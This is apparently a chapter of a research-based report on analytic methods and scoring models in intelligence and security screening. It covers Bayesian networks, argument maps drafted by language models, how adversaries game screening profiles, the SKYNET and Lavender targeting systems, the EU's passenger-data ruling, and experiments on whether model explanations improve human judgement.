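Analysts can apply these rules by eye, which is their main advantage over Bayesian arithmetic, but the rules can give poor answers. Under the last rule, ten independent "likely" arguments count for no more than one, which prevents double counting but also ignores real corroboration. Taking the weakest link can produce too high a rating. If an attack requires three independent conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 34 per cent, but the rule would still give the rating for 70 per cent.

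### The BARD experiments

Tecuci's group and van Gelder's both took part in CREATE, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that funded four teams to build software for group reasoning. Another team, at Monash University in Australia, built BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi). Nicholson and Korb (2020) describe it as a way for small groups with little training to build a Bayesian network together. Each analyst chooses variables, draws arrows between them, fills in the probabilities and tries out scenarios, and must publish her own attempt at each step before seeing anyone else's. The software also turns the finished network into a draft explanation in plain English.

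Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, first tested BARD without the group features. They gave 59 members of the public three invented problems, including one about a cyberattack. Participants with BARD earned 48 per cent of the available marks, compared with 32 per cent for those who had a blank document and general advice on reasoning. On questions that asked directly for a probability, the scores were 48 and 20 per cent. The BARD group had 3.5 hours for training and the other group had 1.5, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

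Korb and colleagues then tested the whole system over five weeks. They randomly assigned 198 of 256 volunteers to 25 BARD teams and the other 58 to work alone with ordinary office software and training in pen-and-paper methods. Markers who didn't know the source of each report awarded points for correct answers and sound justifications.

| Problem | Points available | People working alone | BARD teams |
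|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

On the three problems, the BARD teams' advantage over people working alone was between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. IARPA had set a final target of 1.0, which such techniques have rarely reached. The cyberattack problem was about dependent evidence, the source of error in the example of reservists and field hospitals. BARD teams did much better on it than individuals but earned at most a third of the points.

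These are the best results for any method in this section, but the test was narrow. The experimenters chose problems that suit Bayesian networks and gave participants the probabilities they needed, whereas an analyst watching a foreign army has to come up with them. The trial also compared teams with individuals, so it can't separate the effect of the networks from that of teamwork. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary software would have done better than BARD teams on these problems, and Cruz and colleagues' results suggest that BARD helps even people who work alone. About half the participants in each group dropped out. IARPA's own, larger test of the four systems lost so many unpaid volunteers that it produced no usable data.

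### False precision, size and wrong assumptions

A network that returns 34 per cent can give a false impression of precision, since its inputs are guesses. Analysts can vary the guesses and report how the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. The table below shows the chance of attack for different starting probabilities and different joint ratios for the two military signs. The ratio for the diplomats' families stays at 2.

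| Starting probability | Joint ratio of 3 | Joint ratio of 5 | Joint ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 17% | 25% |
| 5% | 24% | 34% | 46% |
| 10% | 40% | 53% | 64% |

An honest analyst would report that the evidence has made an attack several times more likely, but that the probability could be anywhere from 11 to 64 per cent. The starting probability matters more than the likelihood ratio in this case, so analysts should spend their time on how often such crises have led to war. Writing only that "an attack is possible" would avoid false precision but hide how wide the range is.

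Large networks are also hard to read. A yes-or-no node with three arrows pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Korb and colleagues note that as networks grow it becomes difficult to understand how items of evidence interact, which is why BARD generates explanations. In a network of 50 nodes, an analyst could inspect any one node's probabilities, but she couldn't work through the whole network in her head. She can keep the network smaller by limiting the number of arrows into each node and leaving out variables that sensitivity analysis shows to be unimportant.

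A clear structure with a wrong assumption is more dangerous, because sensitivity analysis may not reveal it. In the first calculation above, every ratio was reasonable and the table was easy to follow, but the answer of 56 per cent was wrong because the table treated two signs of one mobilisation as independent. Varying the ratios would not have added the missing node or revealed a missing hypothesis, such as that the army is mobilising to overthrow its own government.

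The main argument for building networks in groups is that other people may notice what is missing. In an earlier experiment by the BARD team, participants saw network diagrams that they believed came from their group, and could then revise their own. The revised diagrams were substantially better, but the experimenters had selected the diagrams shown to participants in advance, so a real group might help less. A group can also share a blind spot, as US analysts did about Iraq, and averaging six mistaken starting probabilities still gives a mistaken one.

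### Arguments drafted by language models

Language models can now draft in seconds a map or network that would take analysts hours. In 2024 Gabriel Freedman and colleagues at Imperial College London described what they call argumentative large language models. Given a claim, such as "this company is a front", the language model writes arguments for and against it and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the strengths. If the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of 0.8 and one opposing argument of 0.4, its final strength is

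0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7

An analyst who finds that the supporting argument is false can set its score to zero, which lowers the claim's score to 0.3. In fact-checking tests, this method was about as accurate as asking the same language models directly.

Here the displayed structure determines the answer, because only the formula produces it. This improves on written chains of thought, which a model may ignore. But the language model still chooses the arguments and their strengths, and nobody can trace how. If the prompt includes a senior colleague's opinion that the company is a front, the model might raise the strength of the supporting argument from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing its wording. The map would show the higher number but not the colleague's influence, much as a leaky concept score can contain information not indicated by its name. An agency could look for such influence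 by adding and removing these hints, or by having the model rate each argument in a separate session without seeing the claim.

A language model can also write its answer first and then draw an argument map beside it. That map is a post-hoc explanation and may have little to do with the answer. An analyst can test it as she would test written reasoning, by deleting the main supporting argument and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the map.

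Other researchers use language models to supply the parts of a Bayesian network. In 2025 Aliakbar Nafar and colleagues used them to estimate the probabilities in 80 published networks. The estimates were better than random or uniform guesses, and were useful as a starting point where data were scarce. Some of those networks may have been in the models' training text, so the estimates could be worse for a crisis that nobody has written about. The network then calculates the answer without the language model, and an analyst can challenge any of the probabilities.

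The analyst may find it harder to notice an arrow or a hypothesis that a fluent draft leaves out. BARD's rule that analysts publish their own attempt before they see anyone else's would help with this too. If two analysts sketch the network before opening the language model's version, each arrow that appears in only one of the three networks gives them a specific point to debate.

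## Scoring rules in security screening and targeting, and adversaries who game them

A foreign army rarely sees an analyst's Bayesian network, so it can't easily adjust its behaviour to change the result. Airline passengers don't see the rule that selects them for a search either, but they learn the result when screeners search them.

### Testing a profile without seeing it

The US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) in 1999. CAPS compared each passenger's ticket purchases with a secret profile and selected a small percentage of passengers for extra scrutiny, along with a few chosen at random. The government kept the details secret because it expected that criminals who knew them could easily defeat the system.

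*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that secrecy could not protect CAPS. A terrorist group could send members on harmless flights, note which of them the staff never singled out, and choose one of those for the attack, all without learning what the profile contained. Chakrabarti and Strauss guessed that CAPS used a neural network, but the method would work equally well against a rule with three items.

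In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, an airport has enough staff to search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, everyone faces an 8 per cent chance of a search. If it picks 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, someone the profile always misses faces only a 2 per cent chance. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent. The first row below gives their results, and the second applies their formula to a terrorist who has not tested the system and whom the profile would flag half the time.

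| Terrorist | Caught with profile and random checks | Caught with random checks only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the profile misses him | 26% | 29% |
| Has a 50% chance of matching the profile | 51% | 29% |

Compared with purely random checks, the profile is three percentage points less likely to catch a terrorist whose group has tested it, but 22 points more likely to catch one who hasn't tested it. On these figures, random checks would catch more terrorists only if at least 88 per cent of them tested the system first. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought terrorists were patient enough to test the system, and cited reports that the September 2001 hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later attacked.

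They also simulated thousands of attacks. The real distribution of CAPS scores was confidential, so they tried several invented ones. After a few uneventful trips by the same person, CAPS did worse than random selection, even when its profile separated terrorists from other passengers well. This weakens the argument that a black box's greater accuracy justifies using it in screening, since a group that can test a fixed profile can cancel much of that advantage.

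### When a test run deters an attacker

Chakrabarti and Strauss did not consider that a terrorist who tests the system may be discouraged by the result. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, included this possibility in a simple model. An attempt succeeds with probability

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂)

C is the chance that the profile flags the terrorist, and r is the share of unflagged passengers whom staff pick at random. Ordinary screening catches him with probability p₁ and a thorough search with probability p₂. He goes ahead only if his chance of success is at least T, his deterrence threshold.

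Suppose C is 60 per cent, p₁ is 20 per cent, p₂ is 85 per cent, T is 25 per cent, and there are no random checks. A lone terrorist who attacks without testing the system has a 41 per cent chance of success. If he takes a trial flight first, there is a 60 per cent chance that he is flagged and learns that an attack would have only a 15 per cent chance of success. That is below T, so he gives up. There is a 40 per cent chance that he isn't flagged, in which case he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. The trial flight therefore lowers his overall chance of success to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

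The result depends heavily on T. Martonosi and Barnett's example falls in the second row below, and the same calculation gives the other rows.

| Lowest chance of success he accepts | Successful attack without a trial flight | Successful attack after a trial flight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| Between 15% and 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Between 41% and 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

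The cautious terrorist in the third row would have stayed at home if he had not been able to test the system. The example also assumes that he works alone. If two terrorists work together and the profile screens them independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one, and the group's chance of success rises to 51 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett reply that groups are limited in size, and that intelligence services may spot the links between members, so that the profile flags them together.

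They conclude that neither side has made a persuasive case, because nobody knows the key numbers. One earlier study had put C at 90 to 96 per cent, but the profile flagged only six of the 19 hijackers in September 2001. Their rough guesses are 50 per cent for C, 20 per cent for p₁ and 50 per cent for p₂. With those values and no random checks, the airport stops an attempt with probability p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁), or 35 per cent.

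On those guesses, an agency that replaced its scoring rule with a black box that flagged 60 per cent of terrorists instead of 50 would raise the figure only from 35 to 38 per cent, because the search that follows would still often miss the weapon. Keeping the scoring rule but improving both thorough searches and the ordinary screening that everyone goes through by ten percentage points would raise it to 45 per cent.

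### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the subject its standard form in *Strategic Classification* (2015). They describe a game between a Jury, which designs the rule, and a Contestant, whom the rule judges. The Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with features *x* then changes them to whatever *x′* gives the highest value of

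f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where *c* is the cost of the change. Going from "reject" to "accept" is worth 2, so a rejected person changes if some acceptable set of features costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people were really like before they changed, and it chooses the rule with their response in mind.

Suppose a border agency offers a fast lane with lighter checks to people with enough earlier trips, and that everyone with five or more trips is safe and everyone with fewer is a smuggler. The fast lane is worth $900 to anyone, and each extra trip costs $200, so people will buy up to four trips to get in. If the agency announces a threshold of five, a smuggler with one trip can buy four more and qualify. An agency that expects this sets the threshold at nine. A smuggler with four trips would then have to spend $1,000, which is more than the lane is worth, while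 a safe traveller with five can qualify for $800. The agency admits the right people, but some of them have to pay for trips they didn't want.

Finding the best threshold is easy here because people differ in only one way. Hardt and colleagues proved that with many columns and general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, the same kind of difficulty that slows the search for scoring rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can always find such a rule quickly.

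Designers therefore can't count on software to anticipate gaming. With a short scoring rule, they can at least list the ways a smuggler could lower his total and estimate how hard each would be. They would quickly see, for example, that he could easily avoid the two points for paying in cash. They can't make such a list for a random forest with 80 inputs, although they can hire people to try to fool it.

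### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

An agency could keep the threshold for its fast lane secret instead. Whether this helps depends on who finds out.

| Who knows the threshold | If it is 5 trips | If it is 9 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Smugglers with 1 to 4 trips buy their way in | The agency admits the right people, but some buy extra trips |
| Nobody outside the agency | The agency admits the right people, and nobody buys trips | The agency turns away safe people with 5 to 8 trips |
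| Only smugglers | Smugglers with 1 to 4 trips buy their way in | The agency turns away safe people with 5 to 8 trips |

Secrecy works best with a threshold of five, but only if the secret is kept. The case in the bottom row is a serious possibility, because smugglers have more reason than honest travellers to test the system or bribe an official.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark*, a 2021 paper by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, calls the extra error that secrecy causes the "price of opacity". If 600 of 1,000 safe applicants have between five and eight trips, a secret threshold of nine wrongly rejects all 600, while a published one rejects none. The price is negative when secrecy reduces error, as it does with the threshold of five. The paper identifies conditions under which the price is positive. Under those conditions, a designer who wants accurate decisions should publish the rule.

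*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers partial disclosure, in which the designer truthfully announces a list of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a border agency might reveal that its threshold is five, seven or nine. Choosing the best list is NP-hard in general, so it may be impractical to compute.

The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that officials use the threat of gaming to justify more secrecy than they need. Disclosure does harm mainly when people can easily change a feature without changing the behavior it is meant to indicate. For example, a smuggler can switch from cash to a card and keep smuggling. But if he avoids a well-known drug route because it would raise his score, he has to use a slower or more expensive one, which still benefits the agency. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that secrecy can protect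 officials from criticism of a bad rule.

An agency can let cleared analysts, auditors and perhaps judges read its scoring rule without publishing it, by printing it on a classified form. Travellers then see only who gets searched. The objection that interpretable models are easy to game therefore applies mainly to published ones.

Some of the objection still holds, because an official can memorise a rule with four yes-or-no items and repeat it to a smuggler, but would have to copy a random forest. The four items also have only 16 combinations of answers, so a patient group could learn much of the rule from who gets searched. But the group only needs to find someone the rule misses, which it can do without learning the rule. If the group stole the forest, it could test invented travellers until one passed, without understanding how the forest works.

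### Costly features and random checks

Designers can make gaming harder by choosing inputs that are hard to fake. On the vetting form used as an earlier example, omitting a foreign trip is easier than inventing ten years of cleared government service. Records from an airline or bank are harder to alter than answers on a form. But age and nationality are among the hardest features to change, and a rule that relied on them would burden many innocent people who could do nothing about it.

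Random checks keep a minimum risk of being searched even for people who have found a way around the rule. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, an airport thoroughly searches 8 per cent of passengers. Moving two of those percentage points from the profile to random checks would raise the chance of catching a terrorist whom the profile misses from 26 to 27 per cent. The gain is small because a thorough search in the example is only 50 percentage points more likely than ordinary screening to catch a terrorist.

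Random checks also give agencies data on the outcomes for people they did not suspect, which they usually lack. A customs service that searches 100,000 random travellers might find several hundred with undeclared goods, and could check whether its rule would have flagged them. Terrorists are so rare that the same number of searches would probably find none.

### Rotation among equally good models

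An agency can also rotate among the models in the Rashomon set, which are nearly equally accurate, so that its rule changes before opponents learn whom it misses. If two of ten rules would flag a smuggler and the agency picks one of the ten at random each day, he has a 20 per cent chance of being flagged on each trip. Five trips without a flag would not prove that he was safe, because that would happen about a third of the time. Rotation doesn't help if none of the ten rules would flag him.

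Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested this idea on small decision trees. They found every change to people's records that would make the best tree misclassify those people, then gave the altered records to other trees in the set. Trees that had classified the original records much as the best tree did usually misclassified the altered ones too, while trees that had often disagreed with it did much better.

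A simple inequality explains why disagreement matters. On any set of altered records,

error of the second tree ≥ error of the first tree − share of cases on which they disagree

If an attack makes the first tree wrong on 60 per cent of the altered records, and the second tree classifies 10 per cent of them differently, the second is still wrong on at least 50 per cent. An agency therefore needs rules that rely on different evidence, such as one on payments and another on routes, rather than ten versions of the same rule.

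Hsu and colleagues also found that a single short rule is fragile. They proved that if each rule in a rule list checks only one yes-or-no column, changing one column per person can greatly increase the list's errors, unless one outcome is much more common than the other. That exception covers border screening, where almost everyone is harmless, but a smuggler can still evade the rule while barely changing its overall error rate. The proof also treats every column as equally easy to change, although people can't change some of them, such as their age.

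Using varied models helps protect an agency against gaming, but disclosing them makes its training records easier to reconstruct. One small decision tree reveals little about the records it was trained on, but each additional tree adds different information. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the data. The reconstructions became more accurate as the program received more trees, and they improved faster when the trees were more varied.

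This risk comes from sharing the models. If an agency rotates 50 rules on its own computers, outsiders see only who gets searched. But if it sends all 50 to every airport and several foreign partners, someone might use the rules to recover parts of the files on past suspects.

Rotating the rules also makes it more obvious that the choice between equally good rules is arbitrary, since the agency might search a traveller on Tuesday whom it would have let through on Wednesday.

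### The TSA's behaviour checklist

Behaviour-detection officers at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a scoring rule that any officer could follow. They watched airport passengers and added up points for supposed signs of stress, fear and deception. The Intercept published the secret form in March 2015. The form had 92 items, including whistling, exaggerated yawning and arriving late, and it took a point off for women over 55.

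Readers could immediately see the problem with such items, since a tired parent late for a flight may yawn and a terrorist who has read the form can avoid whistling. The leak made the rule easier to game but also let outsiders criticise it item by item, which they couldn't have done with a leaked neural network.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already questioned the programme in 2013, citing research covering more than 400 studies in which people who tried to spot deception from behaviour were right about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Officers at some airports referred passengers for extra screening far more often than officers at others, which suggests that they did not apply the form consistently. A 2011 Department of Homeland Security study found the method better than random selection, but the GAO considered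 the study's design too flawed to support that conclusion. The TSA later cut its list to 36 indicators, and in 2017 the GAO reported that the agency had no valid evidence for 28 of them.

The checklist was an interpretable model that nobody had adequately tested. Officers could follow the arithmetic, but someone still had to judge whether a passenger's stare was "cold", and nobody had shown that this judgment predicted anything.

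### SKYNET

The NSA's SKYNET programme used a random forest to search phone records from Pakistan for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers, according to slides that The Intercept published in 2015. The model used about 80 features of each person's calls and movements. According to a 2016 analysis in Ars Technica, there were 55 million phone users but only seven known couriers available for training and testing.

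One slide gave a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent when the model missed half the couriers. Among 55 million people, that rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms. A later version reportedly lowered the rate to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 people. With so few known couriers, the estimate that the model missed half of them is very uncertain.

The highest score went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders. The slides described him as a member of the group, which he denied. A journalist who travels to meet militants may have phone records much like a courier's. An interpretable model could have made the same mistake, but an analyst who saw that the score came mainly from travel and contacts would have known to ask about his job. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used these scores to choose targets for drone strikes, as some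 commentators feared, or only to choose whom to investigate.

SKYNET also counted frequent changes of handset or SIM card, which people may make to avoid surveillance, so an attempt to game one model can become an input to another. But poor families share phones and traders swap SIM cards to save money, so the signal is far from specific to terrorists.

### Lavender

The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender reportedly scored people from 1 to 100, based on features such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and at one stage marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said a check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10 per cent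 of the time. They also said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the army has published neither the model nor any test results.

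If the 10 per cent figure is right and applies to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A prewar test might understate the errors, because many civilians change phones and addresses when they flee bombing.

| System | Type of model | Public evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS | Secret | Flagged six of the 19 hijackers in 2001 |
| TSA checklist | Scoring rule | GAO found no valid evidence for 28 of 36 later indicators |
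| SKYNET | Random forest | Leaked results based on a handful of known couriers |
| Lavender | Reportedly machine-learned; details secret | Unnamed officers' account of a sample check |

None of the four has a public test record that would satisfy supporters of well-tested black boxes, and the only one with a published rule did badly when auditors examined it. The comparison is therefore not enough to determine which type of model works better in screening or targeting. Agencies may have better evidence in secret, but the GAO examined the TSA's evidence and found it weak.

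### The EU Court's ruling on passenger data

European law restricts the kind of model a government may use more than US policy does. EU countries collect airlines' booking records (passenger name records) and compare them with watch lists and "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission's example of such criteria is in effect a short rule list: the passenger takes a route often used for drug trafficking, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash.

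The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the system but limited it severely. The ruling bars self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It also requires officials to check each automated match using objective criteria, because the system had produced a fairly substantial number of false alarms in 2018 and 2019. The assessment criteria must take account of evidence both for and against a passenger, and must not discriminate directly or indirectly.

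Lawyers disagree about whether an agency may still use a model that learned from data but no longer changes. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the ruling narrowly, as a ban on systems that change their own criteria without human review and systems too opaque for people to challenge the results in court. That may cover most current AI, but he warns that agencies could get around the ban with "the right AI systems".

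Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the ruling a de facto ban on machine learning wherever its use would deprive people of an effective legal remedy. She doubts that agencies will easily find suitable systems, because systems that search for unknown patterns in varied passenger data are likely to be hard to interpret, and agencies will want to keep updating them. She also thinks a technical account of the model may not satisfy the Court, whose concern is whether a passenger can contest the decision. A list of SHAP values might not make that possible, even if it were faithful to the model.

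Janneke Gerards takes a middle position in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023). She finds the key paragraph ambiguous, but thinks it lets agencies use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. She adds that criteria written by officials aren't necessarily fairer, since people also think in stereotypes.

The distinction between learning and opacity matters for interpretable models. The table applies Thönnes's two conditions to three possible systems.

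| System | Changes its own criteria | Officials can explain a match | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule learned from data, then approved and fixed | No | Yes | Probably lawful if it meets the other requirements |
| Random forest learned from data, then fixed | No | Not fully | Disputed |
| Scoring rule that updates its own points without review | Yes | Yes | Unlawful |

On this reading, how a rule was produced matters less than whether officials control and understand it. A government could use software such as RiskSLIM to propose points, let officials examine them, and then keep the rule unchanged until the next review. The random forest would be much harder to defend, because the Court objected that opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match.

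Human review may protect passengers less than the Court hoped. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Court never specified how many false alarms are too many. Officials who face thousands of false matches may not examine each one properly, or may accept those that fit their prejudices.

The ruling also allows a government to keep its criteria secret from smugglers in general, but not from the courts. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, but they need not learn the criteria themselves at that stage. If they do sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

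Intelligence services may access the passenger records only to fight terrorism and serious crime (Kuşkonmaz 2026, *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*). Citing national security does not by itself exempt them from these limits. A service looking for foreign spies would generally need another legal basis and another source of data.

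## Whether analysts judge better with interpretable models

The EU Court relies on officials to catch a system's false matches. Supporters of interpretable models expect officials and analysts to catch more false matches when they can see how the model reached its score. Researchers have tested similar expectations, mainly on members of the public and students. Participants who could see how a model worked did not always judge better.

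### Four outcomes

A researcher who reports that people did "better" with a readable model may mean any of four things:

- **Understanding.** They could predict what the model would return for a new case.
- **Trust.** They were more willing to rely on the model, which is an improvement only if the model deserves it.
- **Error detection.** They noticed when the model was wrong about a particular case.
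- **Decision accuracy.** Their own final judgements, made with the model's help, were more often right.

An analyst can get better at catching a model's mistakes while her own answers become less accurate overall. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 cases in 100. An analyst corrects 6 of those mistakes but also overrules the model in 12 cases where it was right. She ends up with 16 wrong answers, when she would have had 10 by copying the model.

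### The apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether people saw the formula or just its prediction, and whether the formula used all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

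The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well for ordinary apartments. To make the formula produce a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, although someone with one bedroom has little use for them.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate.

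| Outcome | Measure | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Guessing the model's prediction | Best with the two-input formula, worst with the eight-input one |
| Trust | Staying close to the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one |
| Error detection | Marking down the apartment with three bathrooms | Worse |
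| Decision accuracy | Estimating actual sale prices | Little difference on ordinary apartments, worse on an unusual one |

On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better price estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The last row shows a real but unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People without a model made the best estimates for that apartment.

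Participants said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-input formula than in the hidden eight-input one, but they didn't follow it more closely. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same pattern except for the difference in confidence.

### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the two-input formula were good at guessing the inflated price it would predict, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula tended to guess too low because they assumed the model would allow for the layout.

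In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 test apartments before they learned that they would see a model's predictions. When they later saw those predictions beside their first estimates, people who could read the model's formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who couldn't.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. People who saw the formula still did worse on the unusual apartments. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, showing the formula made no significant difference. This fits the overload explanation, which the researchers still call a conjecture.

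An agency could cheaply adopt both remedies, neither of which requires an interpretable model. It could ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see a score, and have software flag unusual cases.

The experiments may not apply to analysts. The participants were laypeople who were new to the formula and received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. An analyst who uses a four-item vetting form every day would probably have memorized the points. The visible and hidden models also used the same formula, so the experiments measure the effect of displaying a model and don't compare a simple model with a complex one.

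The researchers themselves benefited from reading the formula. They saw its large weight on bathrooms and knew at once what kind of apartment it would misprice, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Reading the model helped people looking for its faults but hindered people pricing one apartment after another. An agency might therefore give the full model to a review team and give analysts a shorter display that they can expand.

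### Explanations that hid a bad model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked people to judge a whole model instead of single cases. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often objected to the use of race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

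Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender, which the students had wanted left out, and ignored the two facts they had wanted included. They wrote software to produce three explanations of the model, each of which gave the same answer as the model in at least 97 per cent of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

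| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The last two explanations could leave out race and gender and still match the model because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. The groups were small (9.1 per cent is one person in 11), but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

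Seeing the whole model protected students from a selective account of it. Students who saw the explanation that mentioned race and gender were protected just as well, so the problem was what the other explanations left out. Students who saw those explanations could not tell that anything was missing, and the explanations' high agreement with the model would have falsely reassured them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately made their software omit race and gender, so their result applies most directly to a vendor that wants to hide what its model uses. They also measured only trust, since no student decided a bail case. Law students recognise at once that using race in a bail rule is a fault, but an excessive weight on bathrooms is harder to recognise. People who could read that weight still stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

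Six other students could request different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result is some evidence for letting analysts choose which explanations they see rather than giving them one fixed explanation.

### Teams of people and models

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone usually did better than the people it was helping. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the model 87 per cent, and people with an explained model 75 per cent. The explanations had moved people towards the model's more accurate answers, but using the model alone would have given the best results.

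Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test, and paid them more for correct answers. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words that LIME highlighted or phrases and arguments that a person chose.

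On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent when LIME highlighted the words behind the model's answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. For example, if a model is right about 84 cases in 100, an explanation might make people two percentage points more accurate on those cases and ten points less accurate on the other 16. The gain and the loss would nearly cancel out, but an agency that cared most about the cases its model got wrong would be worse off.

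The book reviews were a partial exception. People could easily recognise most of the model's mistakes in the reviews, and explanations made them about 5 per cent more accurate in those cases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants who saw obvious mistakes learned to rely on the model less.

The team also tried explanations that argued for two answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with the model when it was unsure, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. Doubting a model doesn't lead a person to the right answer if they can't find it alone. For example, an analyst may have good reasons to reject a coup forecast of 10 per cent without knowing whether the true figure is 2 or 30.

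Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw these two-sided explanations, with phrases chosen by a person, called the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence. The first group was not significantly more accurate. An agency that surveyed its analysts about a new tool could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had made them more accurate.

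### What intelligence staff asked for

Studies of intelligence staff provide much more evidence about trust than about accuracy. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A naturalistic investigation of trust, AI, and intelligence work*, collected 30 incidents in which US intelligence staff had gained or lost trust in an AI system. Explainability and performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Explainability therefore matters to staff, but the incidents can't show whether it led them to trust the right systems.

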